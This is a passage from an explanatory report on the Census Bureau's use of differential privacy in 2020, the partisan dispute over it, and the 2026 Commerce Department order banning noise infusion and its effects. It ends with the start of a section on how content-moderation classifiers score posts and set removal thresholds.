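The percentages also look large because the towns are so small. Port Royal's count went from 126 residents to 235, according to Cooper Center's *Census 2020 may count everyone in the right place*. In the same test, no Virginia county or independent city was off by more than 3.1 percent. In another widely cited case, the count for Kalawao County in Hawaii rose from 90 people to 716. Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020) reported that figure more than a year before the Bureau settled on its final system.

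The underlying complaint was still sound. The early algorithm was designed around census tracts and other units that fit inside one another, but town boundaries often cut across tracts. A town's total therefore combined small pieces, each with its own error. IPUMS NHGIS, a project that distributes census data, notes that researchers at a December 2019 workshop identified problems in places with few people. The Bureau's later changes helped. In the April 2021 test, larger tracts tended to lose people. *Final demonstration census data* shows that this relationship disappeared with the final settings, although one tract of 59 people still gained 31.

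The published 2020 results provide better evidence than the Virginia towns. The algorithm protected data on people and housing separately, so the results showed some blocks with residents but only vacant homes, and others with occupied homes but no residents. Dividing people by households sometimes gave less than one person per household. Before the Bureau set the final parameters, state demographers had asked it to prevent such results, but it did not adopt their proposals. At least two companies now sell versions of the data with the anomalies smoothed out.

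### What counts as revealing someone?

Title 13 never defines "identify" in its confidentiality rule. The National Academies panel report *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) lists three possible readings. The word could cover only names and addresses, or also personal characteristics such as race, or even facts about a whole group, such as that everyone on a block is White. The Bureau eventually adopted a broad reading. The critics answer that between 1970 and 2010 it had the narrower aim of stopping outsiders from working out who had given a particular answer.

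The old tables may not have met even the narrower aim, because the last step of the Bureau's attack attached names to records. But the critics are right that the law does not mention differential privacy or a particular level of risk. The Bureau had to choose a way to measure risk, and researchers disagree about which is best.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a woman belongs to a certain ethnic group. The Bureau then publishes data showing that most of her neighbors belong to it, and the attacker's estimate rises to 92 percent. It would have risen to 90 percent even if the Bureau had left her answers out. How much has the Bureau revealed about her?

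| Measure of risk | What it considers | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | How likely the attacker is to be right after publication | 92 percent |
| Before and after | How much the publication changes the attacker's estimate | 32 percentage points |
| With and without the person | How much her own answers change the estimate | 2 percentage points |

Differential privacy uses the third measure. Hotz and colleagues, who called for a moratorium on differential privacy, favor a form of absolute risk in which the attacker must both find the right record and learn something sensitive from it. Their measure is appealing because people presumably care whether a stranger can find out about them, wherever the information comes from. It also lets an agency do less about attacks that are unlikely to succeed.

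Jarmin and colleagues object that judging an agency by absolute risk means blaming it for things an attacker already knew. If a neighbor is already sure of someone's race, the absolute risk is high even if the agency publishes only a blurred national total. An agency would also have to guess what every possible attacker knows. They reject the before-and-after measure as a general standard because it counts ordinary learning as a breach. Research that links smoking with cancer changes what an insurer believes about every smoker, including those who never took part.

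This dispute explains why the two sides drew opposite lessons from one of Kenny and colleagues' results. Their 2021 study predicted the race of voters in North Carolina from their names and neighborhoods. The predictions were wrong for 10.0 percent of them with the original census data and 9.9 percent with the noisier data. Kenny and colleagues took this as a reason to question how much the noise protected privacy. Jarmin and colleagues replied, correctly by the third measure, that such predictions do not reveal anyone's census answers, because they work even for people who were not in the state's 2010 data.

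But the choice of measure is partly a matter of judgment. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Bureau, chose the criteria for comparing the three measures. One criterion, that general inferences should not count as breaches, favors the third measure. They acknowledge that no measure can meet all their criteria. They also point out that an agency can accept differential privacy as a way to measure risk and still reject a particular system that uses it, so a flaw in the 2020 algorithm is not necessarily a flaw in differential privacy itself.

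### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies' panel declined to judge whether differential privacy was suitable for official statistics in general, but it strongly criticized how the Bureau introduced it. The Bureau adopted the method late in its planning, without testing it in a census or preparing an alternative, and kept going when serious problems appeared. It released its main file of detailed results in May 2023, about two years later in the cycle than the equivalent 2010 file. The new file had 36 block-level tables, down from 73 in 2010. Some of the cuts were themselves meant to protect privacy, but the Bureau decided on most of the cuts without consulting users.

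The panel also doubted that the high values of epsilon provided "much actual protection". This was awkward for the Bureau, which had raised epsilon largely to satisfy critics of its accuracy. The panel complained that the Bureau had not published a full account of the attack that justified adding noise. That account appeared in December 2023, after the assessment and more than two years after the redistricting data, too late to inform the original decision. It reported that the 2020 noise largely defeated the attack, which partly answers the panel's doubt about protection.

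For 2030, the National Academies recommended publishing unaltered population totals for every town, county, school district and other unit of government, however small, which would prevent another case like Port Royal. They also recommended weighing the likely harm from disclosure against the value of the data, and considering penalties for people who misuse confidential information. They did not recommend banning noise, and differential privacy remained among the methods they wanted the Bureau to study.

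### What remains open to dispute

A reader could reasonably accept the Bureau's attack results and still think the Bureau protected the wrong things, because race and age may not be sensitive enough to justify errors in small towns' population counts. Another could reasonably answer that a legal promise of confidentiality covers every resident, including those easiest to identify. More simulations will not settle that disagreement, but better evidence about real attackers might narrow it.

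An agency can reject differential privacy and still use another kind of noise, as Britain's statistics office did. When it tried differential privacy on mortality data, it found significant bias in a top-down method like the Bureau's. For its 2021 census, it combined swapping and suppression with small random changes from a lookup table. The European Statistical System recommended a similar method, which limits how far any figure can move. Britain's task was easier than the Bureau's, though, because it publishes no census data for areas with fewer than 100 people.

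Many of the critics were scholars with no evident partisan aim. Ruggles (2018) wrote *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* with help from researchers at several universities, more than two years before Alabama sued. Kenny and colleagues wrote their first draft because the Bureau had asked for comments, and one of their main worries was that racially mixed areas would lose political power. The DC Office of Planning, in a heavily Democratic city, compared the method to a "shell game". The work of Cohen and colleagues shows that Mayfield was wrong to tell Congress that opposition was unanimous, but the opposition did cross party lines.

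## How did the noise become a partisan cause?

Most early complaints about the noise came from people who used census data and wanted it to be more accurate. In 2025, Republican politicians and conservative groups complained instead that the noise had given Democrats seats in Congress and would hide noncitizens in the next census. The claim about seats was false, but it tied an obscure statistical method to a dispute over immigration and political power that far more people cared about.

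### One method, two presidents

The Census Bureau announced in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, that it would use differential privacy. It fixed the final settings in June 2021, under Joe Biden. Career officials made the main decisions under both presidents, although Elliott reports in *Republican Plan to Reform the Census Could Put Everyone's Privacy at Risk*, a WIRED article, that officials under Trump's commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, took what a senior Bureau executive called an "unprecedented" interest in technical matters. Because the work spanned both presidencies, each party could treat the method as the other's. Republican critics blamed Biden, while Elliott pointed out that the Bureau first used it under Trump.

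The method was also linked early on to Ross's plan to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census, which would have given the Bureau one more sensitive fact to protect. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told Talking Points Memo that this made the Bureau determined to strengthen its protections (*Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*). The plan was probably an added reason rather than the original one, since the Bureau had concluded in 2017 that its older methods were too weak. The Supreme Court blocked the question 5–4 in 2019 because it did not believe the Commerce Department's explanation that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act.

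### Alabama's two lawsuits

Alabama sued over the census twice. In 2018, it objected to counting noncitizens for apportionment, the division of House seats among the states, because it expected to lose a seat to states with more immigrants. That suit did not involve noise, and a court dismissed it in 2021.

In March 2021 Alabama sued again, this time to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in redistricting data. It argued that the noise would interfere with drawing new voting maps. Sixteen other states filed a brief in support, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. A federal court refused Alabama's request in June, the state dropped the case, and the Bureau released the data in August.

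The second suit made the dispute political, but a demographer could have made the same complaint. It concerned the accuracy of figures for small areas, which the noise did change. Alabama did not need to claim that the noise favored Democrats, and it asked for the noise to be removed from one set of data.

A more partisan theory appeared around the same time but attracted less notice. In May 2021 Adam Korzeniewski, a former Bureau employee, published an essay, *Fictive Counting*, in The American Mind. He wrote that the census had given Democratic states about 2.5 million more people than an estimate from the previous December had. A gap between a count and an earlier estimate doesn't show which one was wrong, but the essay still became evidence in a lawsuit four years later.

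### A new complaint in 2025

Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's plan for the next Republican president, called for a citizenship question on the census. An open letter on Scott Aaronson's blog says the 2026 ban fulfilled a promise by the plan's architects. It also traces the ban to the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House budget office.

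In an August 2025 explainer, the Center said that differential privacy "may have played a significant role" in tilting apportionment and redistricting toward Democrats. It also objected that even with a citizenship question on the form, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" as long as the Bureau uses differential privacy. In a separate strategy document, the Center proposed that the government republish "corrected" 2020 results, without the noise and without noncitizens.

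Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, soon put similar ideas into a bill, the COUNT Act. According to the Census Project's *Citizen Only Updated National Tally Act*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to begin adding a citizenship question to the 2030 census. Other agencies would have to give the department immigration, passport, Social Security and Medicaid records to establish the citizenship of everyone in the country. The Bureau would have to stop using differential privacy within six months and explain how it would guarantee people's privacy without it. The bill attracted only eight cosponsors, so most Republicans in Congress had not yet publicly joined the cause.

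In September America First Legal sued on behalf of two Republican clubs in Florida, including the University of South Florida College Republicans, and the clubs' presidents. Their *Amended Complaint* (2025) against the commerce secretary asked the court to declare the 2020 census report unlawful, order a new one, and forbid the same methods in 2030. It cited Korzeniewski's essay for the claim about Democratic states. It also relied on a 1997 law that lets people sue over statistical methods that add or subtract people "as a result of statistical inference". Congress wrote that law to address sampling, which estimates how many people a census has missed, whereas the Bureau's noise blurs the results of a completed count without estimating anything.

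On October 6, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, brought the argument to a much larger audience. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (2025), he said that the Biden administration's census had miscounted fourteen states and wrongly given Democrats six House seats. He blamed differential privacy for part of the error and asked the Bureau to republish the 2020 census from "the raw data", drop differential privacy and ask about citizenship in 2030.

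Banks's post on X about the letter received more than 8.5 million views, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* (2026). Others treated the supposed error as a crime. Peter Bernegger, an activist who disputes election results, wrote that someone had manipulated the census with "a secret algorithm", although the Bureau had published the algorithm's code. The Washington Times said in an editorial that the noise "formalized the publication of fraudulent information". A popular anonymous account accused Abowd of stealing the House.

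Trey Mayfield's charge before the House subcommittee in November was narrower. It concerned local figures, which noise had at least changed.

Some of the method's supporters also simplified. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a civil rights coalition, said that differential privacy "does not move people around from one place to another". The Bureau's adjustment did take people out of some blocks' counts and add them to others, though nobody's address changed.

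### Did the noise move House seats?

The noise could not have shifted any seats between states, because the Bureau did not add it to the state totals. The Bureau also published those totals on April 26, 2021, before it chose the noise settings in June and applied them later that month. Trump's own administration gave these dates when it defended the census in court against America First Legal. Differential privacy was "not used in any way on the apportionment count", according to the Commerce Department's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

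Steven Ruggles, one of the most persistent academic critics of differential privacy, agrees. He told Talking Points Memo that neither it nor the older swapping method could have affected apportionment, and that getting rid of differential privacy would have no political effect.

The errors in Banks's fourteen states were real, however. After each census, the Bureau runs a separate survey to estimate how many people it missed or counted twice. The 2020 survey found that the census had significantly overcounted eight states and undercounted six, while the 2010 survey had found no significant error in any state. The largest errors were an undercount of 5.04 percent in Arkansas and an overcount of 6.79 percent in Hawaii. Florida's undercount was 3.48 percent, or about 760,000 people, and it had missed another House seat by only 171,561 people. *Census Battle* (Lucas, 2026), an article for the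 conservative Daily Signal, adds that several overcounted states leaned Democratic and several undercounted ones leaned Republican.

Republicans in Florida therefore had a reasonable complaint about the count, and a more accurate count might have given their state another seat. But these errors arose when the Bureau missed people or counted them twice, before it added any noise to the data. The survey also can't show exactly which seats were wrong, because it is an estimate from a sample and leaves out remote parts of Alaska and everyone in group housing, such as dormitories and nursing homes.

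Defenders of the census can point out that no noise was added to the state totals used to apportion House seats. This is a much better reply than the one they sometimes give, that Texas and Florida gained seats in 2020 while California lost one, because a state can gain seats and still deserve more.

Banks had a stronger argument about redistricting. The noise did change the populations of census blocks, and outsiders could not see the original figures. But in the letter, Banks confused blocks with voting districts. Errors in blocks partly cancel when the blocks are combined into a district, and Kenny and colleagues had found that, with the final settings, errors in congressional districts were small. The Commerce Department told the Florida court that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of how much block errors added up in any district.

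### The lawsuit drops the noise

America First Legal's suit had a second target, which gradually replaced the first. During the pandemic, the Bureau found that about 5,500 occupied group facilities had no population count. It estimated the missing numbers instead of recording zero, a practice called imputation. The plaintiffs said this had created "fictitious persons" in dormitories that students had already left. The Commerce Department answered that its rules count students where they usually live, and that the estimates had added 169,000 people nationally. Florida gained 16,500 of them, the second most of any state, so imputation had helped the state whose residents were suing.

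In November 2025 the plaintiffs listed the facts they considered beyond dispute. University of South Florida College Republicans' *Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2025) said only that the noise had changed counts "at the census block level", not that it had changed any state's total.

A three-judge court dismissed the case on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline. Two weeks later they filed a new complaint, which focused on imputation across the whole census. They said the Bureau had added 10.9 million people this way, or 3.4 percent of the population. Their argument no longer included the noise, which the Commerce Department banned four months later.

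The court dismissed the new complaint 2–1 on July 7. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown that imputation caused Florida's undercount, that a ruling could not fix the harm they alleged, and that they had still sued too late. Florida had a slightly higher share of imputed residents than the country, so removing them would apparently have made its undercount worse. In their appeal to the Supreme Court, University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), the plaintiffs replied that they wanted the Bureau to count the people it had missed, not just subtract the ones it had imputed. They also adopted dissenting judge Steven Merryday's point that people have no case until they have proof of a miscount, and by then it is too late for a remedy.

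Florida and Texas filed a brief supporting the appeal. The Trump administration continued to oppose it, and in October 2026 its Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* describes the dispute as one about imputation and the deadline for suing. The justices were due to consider the case on November 13, but the Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) showed no ruling as of November 28. Neither Alabama nor America First Legal won an order against the noise, so no court forced the Commerce Department to ban it.

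### Accuracy, a new count, or noncitizens?

The opponents say they want accurate figures that people can understand. Banks wrote that states needed "a clear picture of their voting districts", and a person can reasonably want that without caring which party benefits. But states can get exact populations for blocks and districts without a ban on all noise. Swapping, for instance, had kept block totals exact. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, the Bureau last published redistricting data with no noise at all in 1980, when the data had much less detail on race and geography and did not separate adults from children.

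Critics suspect other motives. The mathematician Moon Duchin, who has studied how noise affects voting maps, told Elliott that opponents were using differential privacy as "an excuse to redo the census". The redistricting expert Jeffrey Wice, quoted in iNFOnews' *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results as part of wider GOP attack*, saw the Florida suit as part of an effort to keep the House under Republican control. The documents strongly support Duchin's suspicion, at least for the advocates, who were open about what they wanted. The plaintiffs asked for a new 2020 report, Banks asked the Bureau to republish its results, and the Center for Renewing America wanted a version without noncitizens.

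The more serious charge is that opponents want to find out which individuals are noncitizens. Abowd told Talking Points Memo that the Center wants unprotected citizenship data for each block "because they want to know who the noncitizens are in that block". The Center's phrase "the status of individuals" lends this some support. The researcher danah boyd explained to Elliott that census law keeps the police from seeing anyone's answers, but doesn't forbid them to work out identities from published tables and match the results to their own databases.

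The Center may also have been writing loosely about numbers of noncitizens, since its main stated aim is to leave them out of apportionment. That aim would not require an end to the noise, because the Bureau could publish exact state totals for citizens just as it did for everyone in 2020. Accurate block data would matter more to a state that wanted to draw districts with equal numbers of citizens, which would be a political aim but would not involve identifying anyone. The COUNT Act is similarly ambiguous. It would assemble citizenship records on the whole population, but it would also require the Bureau to guarantee the privacy of individual answers. The documents show that opponents wanted more exact citizenship data and saw the noise as an obstacle, but they do not prove a plan to track down particular people.

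There is less evidence about the Commerce Department's motive. Its spokesperson cited public confidence in the statistics, and the department did not answer questions from Talking Points Memo about the change. In its December 2025 court filing, the department called the risks of disclosure "serious" and said that noise let the Bureau publish local data without endangering people's privacy. The filing also rejected the claim about House seats, six months before the ban. It doesn't prove that the department's leaders approved of the noise, because government lawyers defend past decisions that their superiors may dislike.

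The administration's other plans for the census make a connection with citizenship more plausible. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) describes a Harvard event in October 2026 at which the moderator said that the White House budget office was reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question in 2030 and to reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, the proposed rule would still count permanent residents and some refugees, but not undocumented immigrants, foreign students or many skilled workers on temporary visas. The administration evidently shares much of the Center's agenda on citizenship, but no public document shows that this agenda was the reason for the ban.

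## What did the 2026 ban order, and what has it changed?

The ban, Department Administrative Order 216-26, forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to official statistics and directs them to publish less detail instead. In its first six months, it delayed the Census Bureau's largest survey and disrupted planning for the 2030 census. Many statisticians expect heavy losses of data, but these are still mostly predictions.

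### The text of the order

The Department of Commerce order applies to every statistical product that the two agencies release to the public. It exempts data they share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and work for paying clients that uses no legally protected data. John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, listed products that had relied on the banned methods. The twelve entries include statistics on new businesses, commuting and veterans' employment, as well as the whole 2020 census. CTData, a Connecticut data organization, reproduced the list in *Differential Privacy*.

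The order gives coarsening and suppression their usual meanings. It defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The order names no specific method, but this wording plainly covers differential privacy. It fits swapping less well, because swapping exchanges real values between records without adding any.

Section 5 ranks the three categories. Agencies must prefer coarsening for all products. They may use suppression only "as a last resort", when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product. They may not use noise at all. The same section commits the department to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance "for each statistical product", which is in tension with banning noise for every product, even where it would do the least damage.

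The clause that preserves other law, including the confidentiality duty in Title 13, protects census respondents better than it protects data users. If an agency can't safely publish a table without noise, it can obey both Title 13 and the order by withholding the table, so the clause will rarely, if ever, lead agencies to use noise again.

The order also requires the head of each agency, working with the department's lawyers, to evaluate the laws that apply to each product before releasing it. It states that the confidentiality laws for census responses and for some economic data require different levels of protection. The lawyers could conclude that some products need less protection than they have had. George Cook, the Census Bureau's acting director, has said that the Bureau's interpretation of Title 13 has not changed.

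### How the Census Bureau reads it

The Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people that clears the Bureau's releases, is responsible for carrying out the order, according to Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026), a guide for North Carolina. The board set out its first rules in July, and Bureau leaders answered questions about them for more than an hour at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. Hart, who heads the neutral Data Foundation, gives details of that session in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), as do three critics of the order in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026).

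| Method | Status for official products |
|---|---|
| Rounding, grouping, ranges | Preferred |
| Suppression | Last resort |
| Differential privacy and other random changes to data | Banned |
| Swapping | Banned |
| Synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) as the published product | Banned |
| Synthetic data for filling in missing answers, modeling small areas or testing code | Allowed |
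| Releasing a random subsample of records | Allowed |
| Random rounding | Allowed with approval for each product, but not for the 2030 census |

Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, told the audience that the Bureau and most academic work of the past 20 years had classified swapping as noise. Under this reading, the ban also covered swapping, so the Bureau could not fall back on the method it used from 1990 to 2010.

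Random rounding is harder to classify. An agency that uses it might publish a count of 3 as 5 three times out of five and as 0 the rest of the time, so that the figure is right on average. Jarosz and colleagues describe the permitted random methods as leaving individual records intact. But adding noise to a count does too, so this can't fully explain the distinction. A better argument is that readers of a rounded figure know its maximum possible error.

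The ban covers only what the Bureau publishes in its own name. Its employees may still use noise in working papers, journal articles and conference talks if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Outside researchers who work with confidential records in the government's secure research centers may do the same.

The order also leaves earlier publications unchanged. Senator Banks and others had wanted the Bureau to republish the 2020 census without noise, but the order does not require this. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. New population estimates therefore still build on the noisy 2020 figures.

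The Bureau will still add noise to statistics from the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which compiles data on jobs and workers from state unemployment insurance records. About a dozen states require noise in their agreements to share those records. Because the Bureau treats the program as a single product, it will keep the noise until it can revise the agreements.

### The government's case

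The order's only explanation is its commitment to accuracy. Cook gave a fuller one in August on the Census Bureau's blog, writing that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were "less accurate and less trustworthy". In Boston, Cook called the order "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau would publish more or less what it had collected. Officials there argued that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain, while anyone can see a blank cell or a rounded number and allow for it. They added that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise.

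The argument about trust has some merit. Simon Kissane, a reader commenting on Dwork's *An American privacy emergency* (2026), an open letter against the order, pointed to the 2020 results for Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York, which show 17 Native Americans and 12 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Kissane doubted that these residents existed, but could not tell whether the figures came from noise, mistakes on the forms or real people. If the Bureau had suppressed the figures, readers would at least have known something was missing.

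Jarosz and colleagues report, however, that the officials offered anecdotes but no research to show that noise had damaged trust. The under secretary for economic affairs, whose office helped develop the policy, did not attend.

Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, acknowledged the drawbacks: "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." The officials presented the tradeoff between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy decision, and the department has now put accuracy first.

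### The statisticians' case

At least three people in the Boston audience accepted that political leaders may put accuracy first, but objected that banning a method is a technical choice. The Bureau's experts would normally make such a choice after outside review, and the department skipped that step.

Critics also doubt that the order will make the data more accurate. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that newer methods often distort figures less than rounding does. Rounding to the nearest ten, for example, changes a count by 2.5 people on average if all last digits are equally common. Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1, as in the earlier example of a block with 10 residents, changes it by 1 person on average. But rounding never moves a count by more than 5, while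 noise occasionally moves one much further.

Rounded figures may also fail to add up. Ten villages with 14 residents each have 140 people in total, but if an agency rounds each count to 10, they appear to have 100. If the agency instead added noise to each count, the errors would partly cancel in the total.

APDU notes that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about the order. These positions are consistent because a demographer who thought the 2020 noise was too heavy could have asked for less noise, for swapping, or for exact population totals for every town. The order rules out the first two, and the Bureau could have provided the third without the order.

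The concern also extends well beyond privacy researchers. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay to the Bureau's largest survey. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Home Builders, the National Restaurant Association, the market research company Nielsen, and IPUMS, the data project founded by Steven Ruggles, a leading critic of differential privacy. The letter asked the department to fix the delay, not to revoke the order, so it doesn't show that every signatory wants noise back. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence for the policy itself, according to Brookings.

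The strongest criticism comes from the open letter by Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, and six others, including Abowd. They argue that the order serves political interests and will weaken protection, make statistics less useful, or both.

### How four grouped totals can reveal four employers

Dwork and the other signatories extend Nathan Goldschlag's brewery example to show that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. If a county has one brewery, the county's total number of brewery workers reveals that company's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the total to learn the other's size. The natural remedy is to combine businesses into larger groups.

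Suppose a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The employee numbers are invented.

| Town | Brewery | Bottler |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 15 |
| South Bend | 25 | 30 |

The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau may not reveal any of the four numbers, so it publishes only totals that combine two businesses:

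- beer-related jobs in North Bend: 55
- beer-related jobs in South Bend: 55
- brewing jobs in the county: 65
- beer-related jobs at publicly owned companies: 70

Call the number of jobs at the North Bend brewery x. The two breweries have 65 jobs, so the South Bend brewery has 65 − x. The two publicly owned companies have 70, so the South Bend bottler has 70 − x. These last two businesses are the ones in South Bend, which has 55 jobs in all:

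(65 − x) + (70 − x) = 55

Therefore x is 40. Subtraction gives 15 for the other business in North Bend, and 25 and 30 for the two in South Bend. Anyone can work out the size of all four businesses without inside knowledge, even though the Bureau published only grouped figures.

The ownership total makes this possible when combined with the other three totals, though each looks safe by itself. With only the other three, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 11 to 54 jobs, assuming every business has at least one worker.

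If the Bureau instead added noise and published 53, 58, 66 and 68, the same algebra would give 38, 15, 28 and 30. Those answers are still close to the truth, so hiding a whole business takes more noise than this. But the attacker could no longer be sure of any of them.

The open letter goes too far in concluding that coarsening can't be fixed. The Bureau could withhold the ownership total, or it could round all four totals to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up, so that a reader could only narrow the number of jobs at the North Bend brewery to between 33 and 46. Either step would give users less information, and the Bureau would have to look for dangerous combinations across all its tables. Suppression creates a similar problem, as Quinterno notes, because hiding one number often means hiding several others from which a reader could calculate it. With differential privacy, the Bureau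 could add up the privacy loss from all its tables. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace this accounting.

### What has happened so far

The clearest effect is a delay in results from the American Community Survey, which asks households every year about subjects such as income, education, housing and health insurance. On August 4, the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely while it looked for a way to publish them under the order. It released them on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual.

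The data themselves seem intact. In *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), CTData compared a sample of the new tables, chosen for their small counts, with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or missing data. This counts against predictions of immediate, severe losses.

This is an easy test, though, because the release covers only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for some supplemental tables, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026). Smaller places have the greatest privacy risk and the most pressure to remove detail. Comparing published tables also can't show whether the people in them have less protection than before.

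The survey's five-year results cover places of every size and will be a better test of the policy. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that in mid-October the Bureau still had no release date for them or for the individual records that researchers use. The five-year results normally come out in December, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates* (2026) now gives January 2027 as the target. The 2021-2025 results will show only part of the effect, because four of the five years come from before the order. The first five-year results collected entirely under the new rules will cover 2025 to 2029.

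The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had been planning to adopt noise, moved faster and left it out of a June 10 report on foreign investment, six days after the order. The Census Bureau took down several web pages and working papers about privacy and noise, and later restored some of them, according to Georgetown CCF.

### What officials plan and critics predict

The most alarming estimate concerns the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, local statistics on employment and pay. Georgetown CCF reports that in a Census Bureau simulation, only about 10 percent of the data now published in these indicators could be released without noise. This loss hasn't happened, because the jobs program that produces them is keeping its noise for now. The Bureau might find better substitutes than the ones it simulated, but if the estimate is even roughly right, it will have to keep this exception or lose most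 of these statistics.

Officials said in Boston that they were not discontinuing any product because of the order. An unnamed Bureau employee quoted by NPR in June called the order "cataclysmic" and predicted "the end of a lot of our data production" if it lasted. Both could turn out to be right if the Bureau keeps publishing the products but drops most of their local figures. In North Carolina, 59 percent of towns and cities have no more than 2,500 residents, and 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000.

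People who need finer detail could apply to use confidential records in a secure research center. That works better for a university economist than for a rural fire district, which may have no center nearby and no staff to send.

The Bureau had planned to protect the 2030 census with noise and now has to redesign that protection. It intends to publish test data in 2027, gather comments and make decisions in 2028. The test data will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, so outsiders can measure both the accuracy of the new methods and how well they protect confidentiality. Critics who tested the 2020 system had no such file, so they had to compare its noisy figures with figures protected by swapping.

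The redistricting data matter most politically. Officials promised to keep as much of the existing detail as confidentiality allows, but warned that the 1980 file, the last one without noise, was sparse. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2030 file to be less detailed than the 2020 one. If the 2030 file, like the 1980 one, lacked counts of voting-age residents by race for small areas, minority voters would find it harder to win Voting Rights Act cases. The Bureau has not yet decided which tables to publish.

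### The proposal to stop asking about race

On September 9, the Trump administration proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The census has covered the topic since the first count in 1790. The plan would also prohibit a question about sexual orientation and exclude noncitizens without green cards from a key set of results, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*.

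Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cited the noise ban as a reason for removing questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and they call that reason a pretext. The ban does have a real technical connection to the removal, because detailed race tables for small blocks are hard to protect without noise, and if the Bureau doesn't ask about race, its tables can't reveal anyone's answer.

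But the order does not require the Bureau to stop asking the question. The Bureau could keep it and publish the answers only for larger areas, which is what coarsening ordinarily means. Some conservatives also objected to the government's race statistics for reasons unrelated to noise. Project 2025 called for a review of the Biden administration's changes to the race and ethnicity categories, citing fears that they would favor progressive causes. In May, before the order, the Bureau halted plans to use the new categories in the American Community Survey. Rejecting new categories is a much smaller step than dropping the subject, so this history doesn't prove that the department banned noise to end the race question. But it suggests that the ban gave people who already distrusted the data another argument.

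The administration has to send Congress its list of question topics by April 1, 2027, and Congress has final authority over the census. Removing the question would do more lasting damage to the data than coarsening the answers. The Bureau keeps the original records behind a coarsened table and could publish more detail later, but it could never recover answers it had not collected.

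## Why did content moderation classifiers divide the parties?

Social media platforms penalized conservative users more often than liberal ones, and many Republicans took the gap as proof of political bias. Such a gap can also appear without bias, because a classifier that applies the same standard to every post will still remove more posts from a group that breaks the rules more often. But the rules depend on judgments that the parties dispute, and better engineering won't resolve those disputes. Republican officials responded with state laws, investigations and cuts to research funding, and Meta weakened its enforcement.

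### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier learns from posts that people have already labeled. Suppose a platform wants to remove threats. It pays reviewers to mark thousands of posts as threatening or harmless, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those labels as closely as possible. For each new post, the model combines the features of the text into a single number z and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

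p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the penalty is −log p for a post labeled as a threat and −log(1 − p) for one labeled as harmless, where p is the model's estimated probability that the post is a threat. Confident mistakes therefore get a much larger penalty than hesitant ones. With enough examples, the model may learn to give "I'll kill you" a high score and "I'll kill you at chess tonight" a low one. But it learns only from the labels, so if reviewers regularly mistake a certain kind of joke for a threat, the model will give those jokes high scores.

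The platform then chooses a threshold. Let r be the harm of removing an innocent post and m the harm of missing a real violation. If the score p is an accurate probability, removing the post does an expected harm of (1 − p) · r, and leaving it up does p · m. Removal is the better choice when

p > r / (r + m)

A platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation should therefore set its threshold at 0.8, while one that considers them equally bad should set it at 0.5. Data cannot determine r and m, because they are value judgments.

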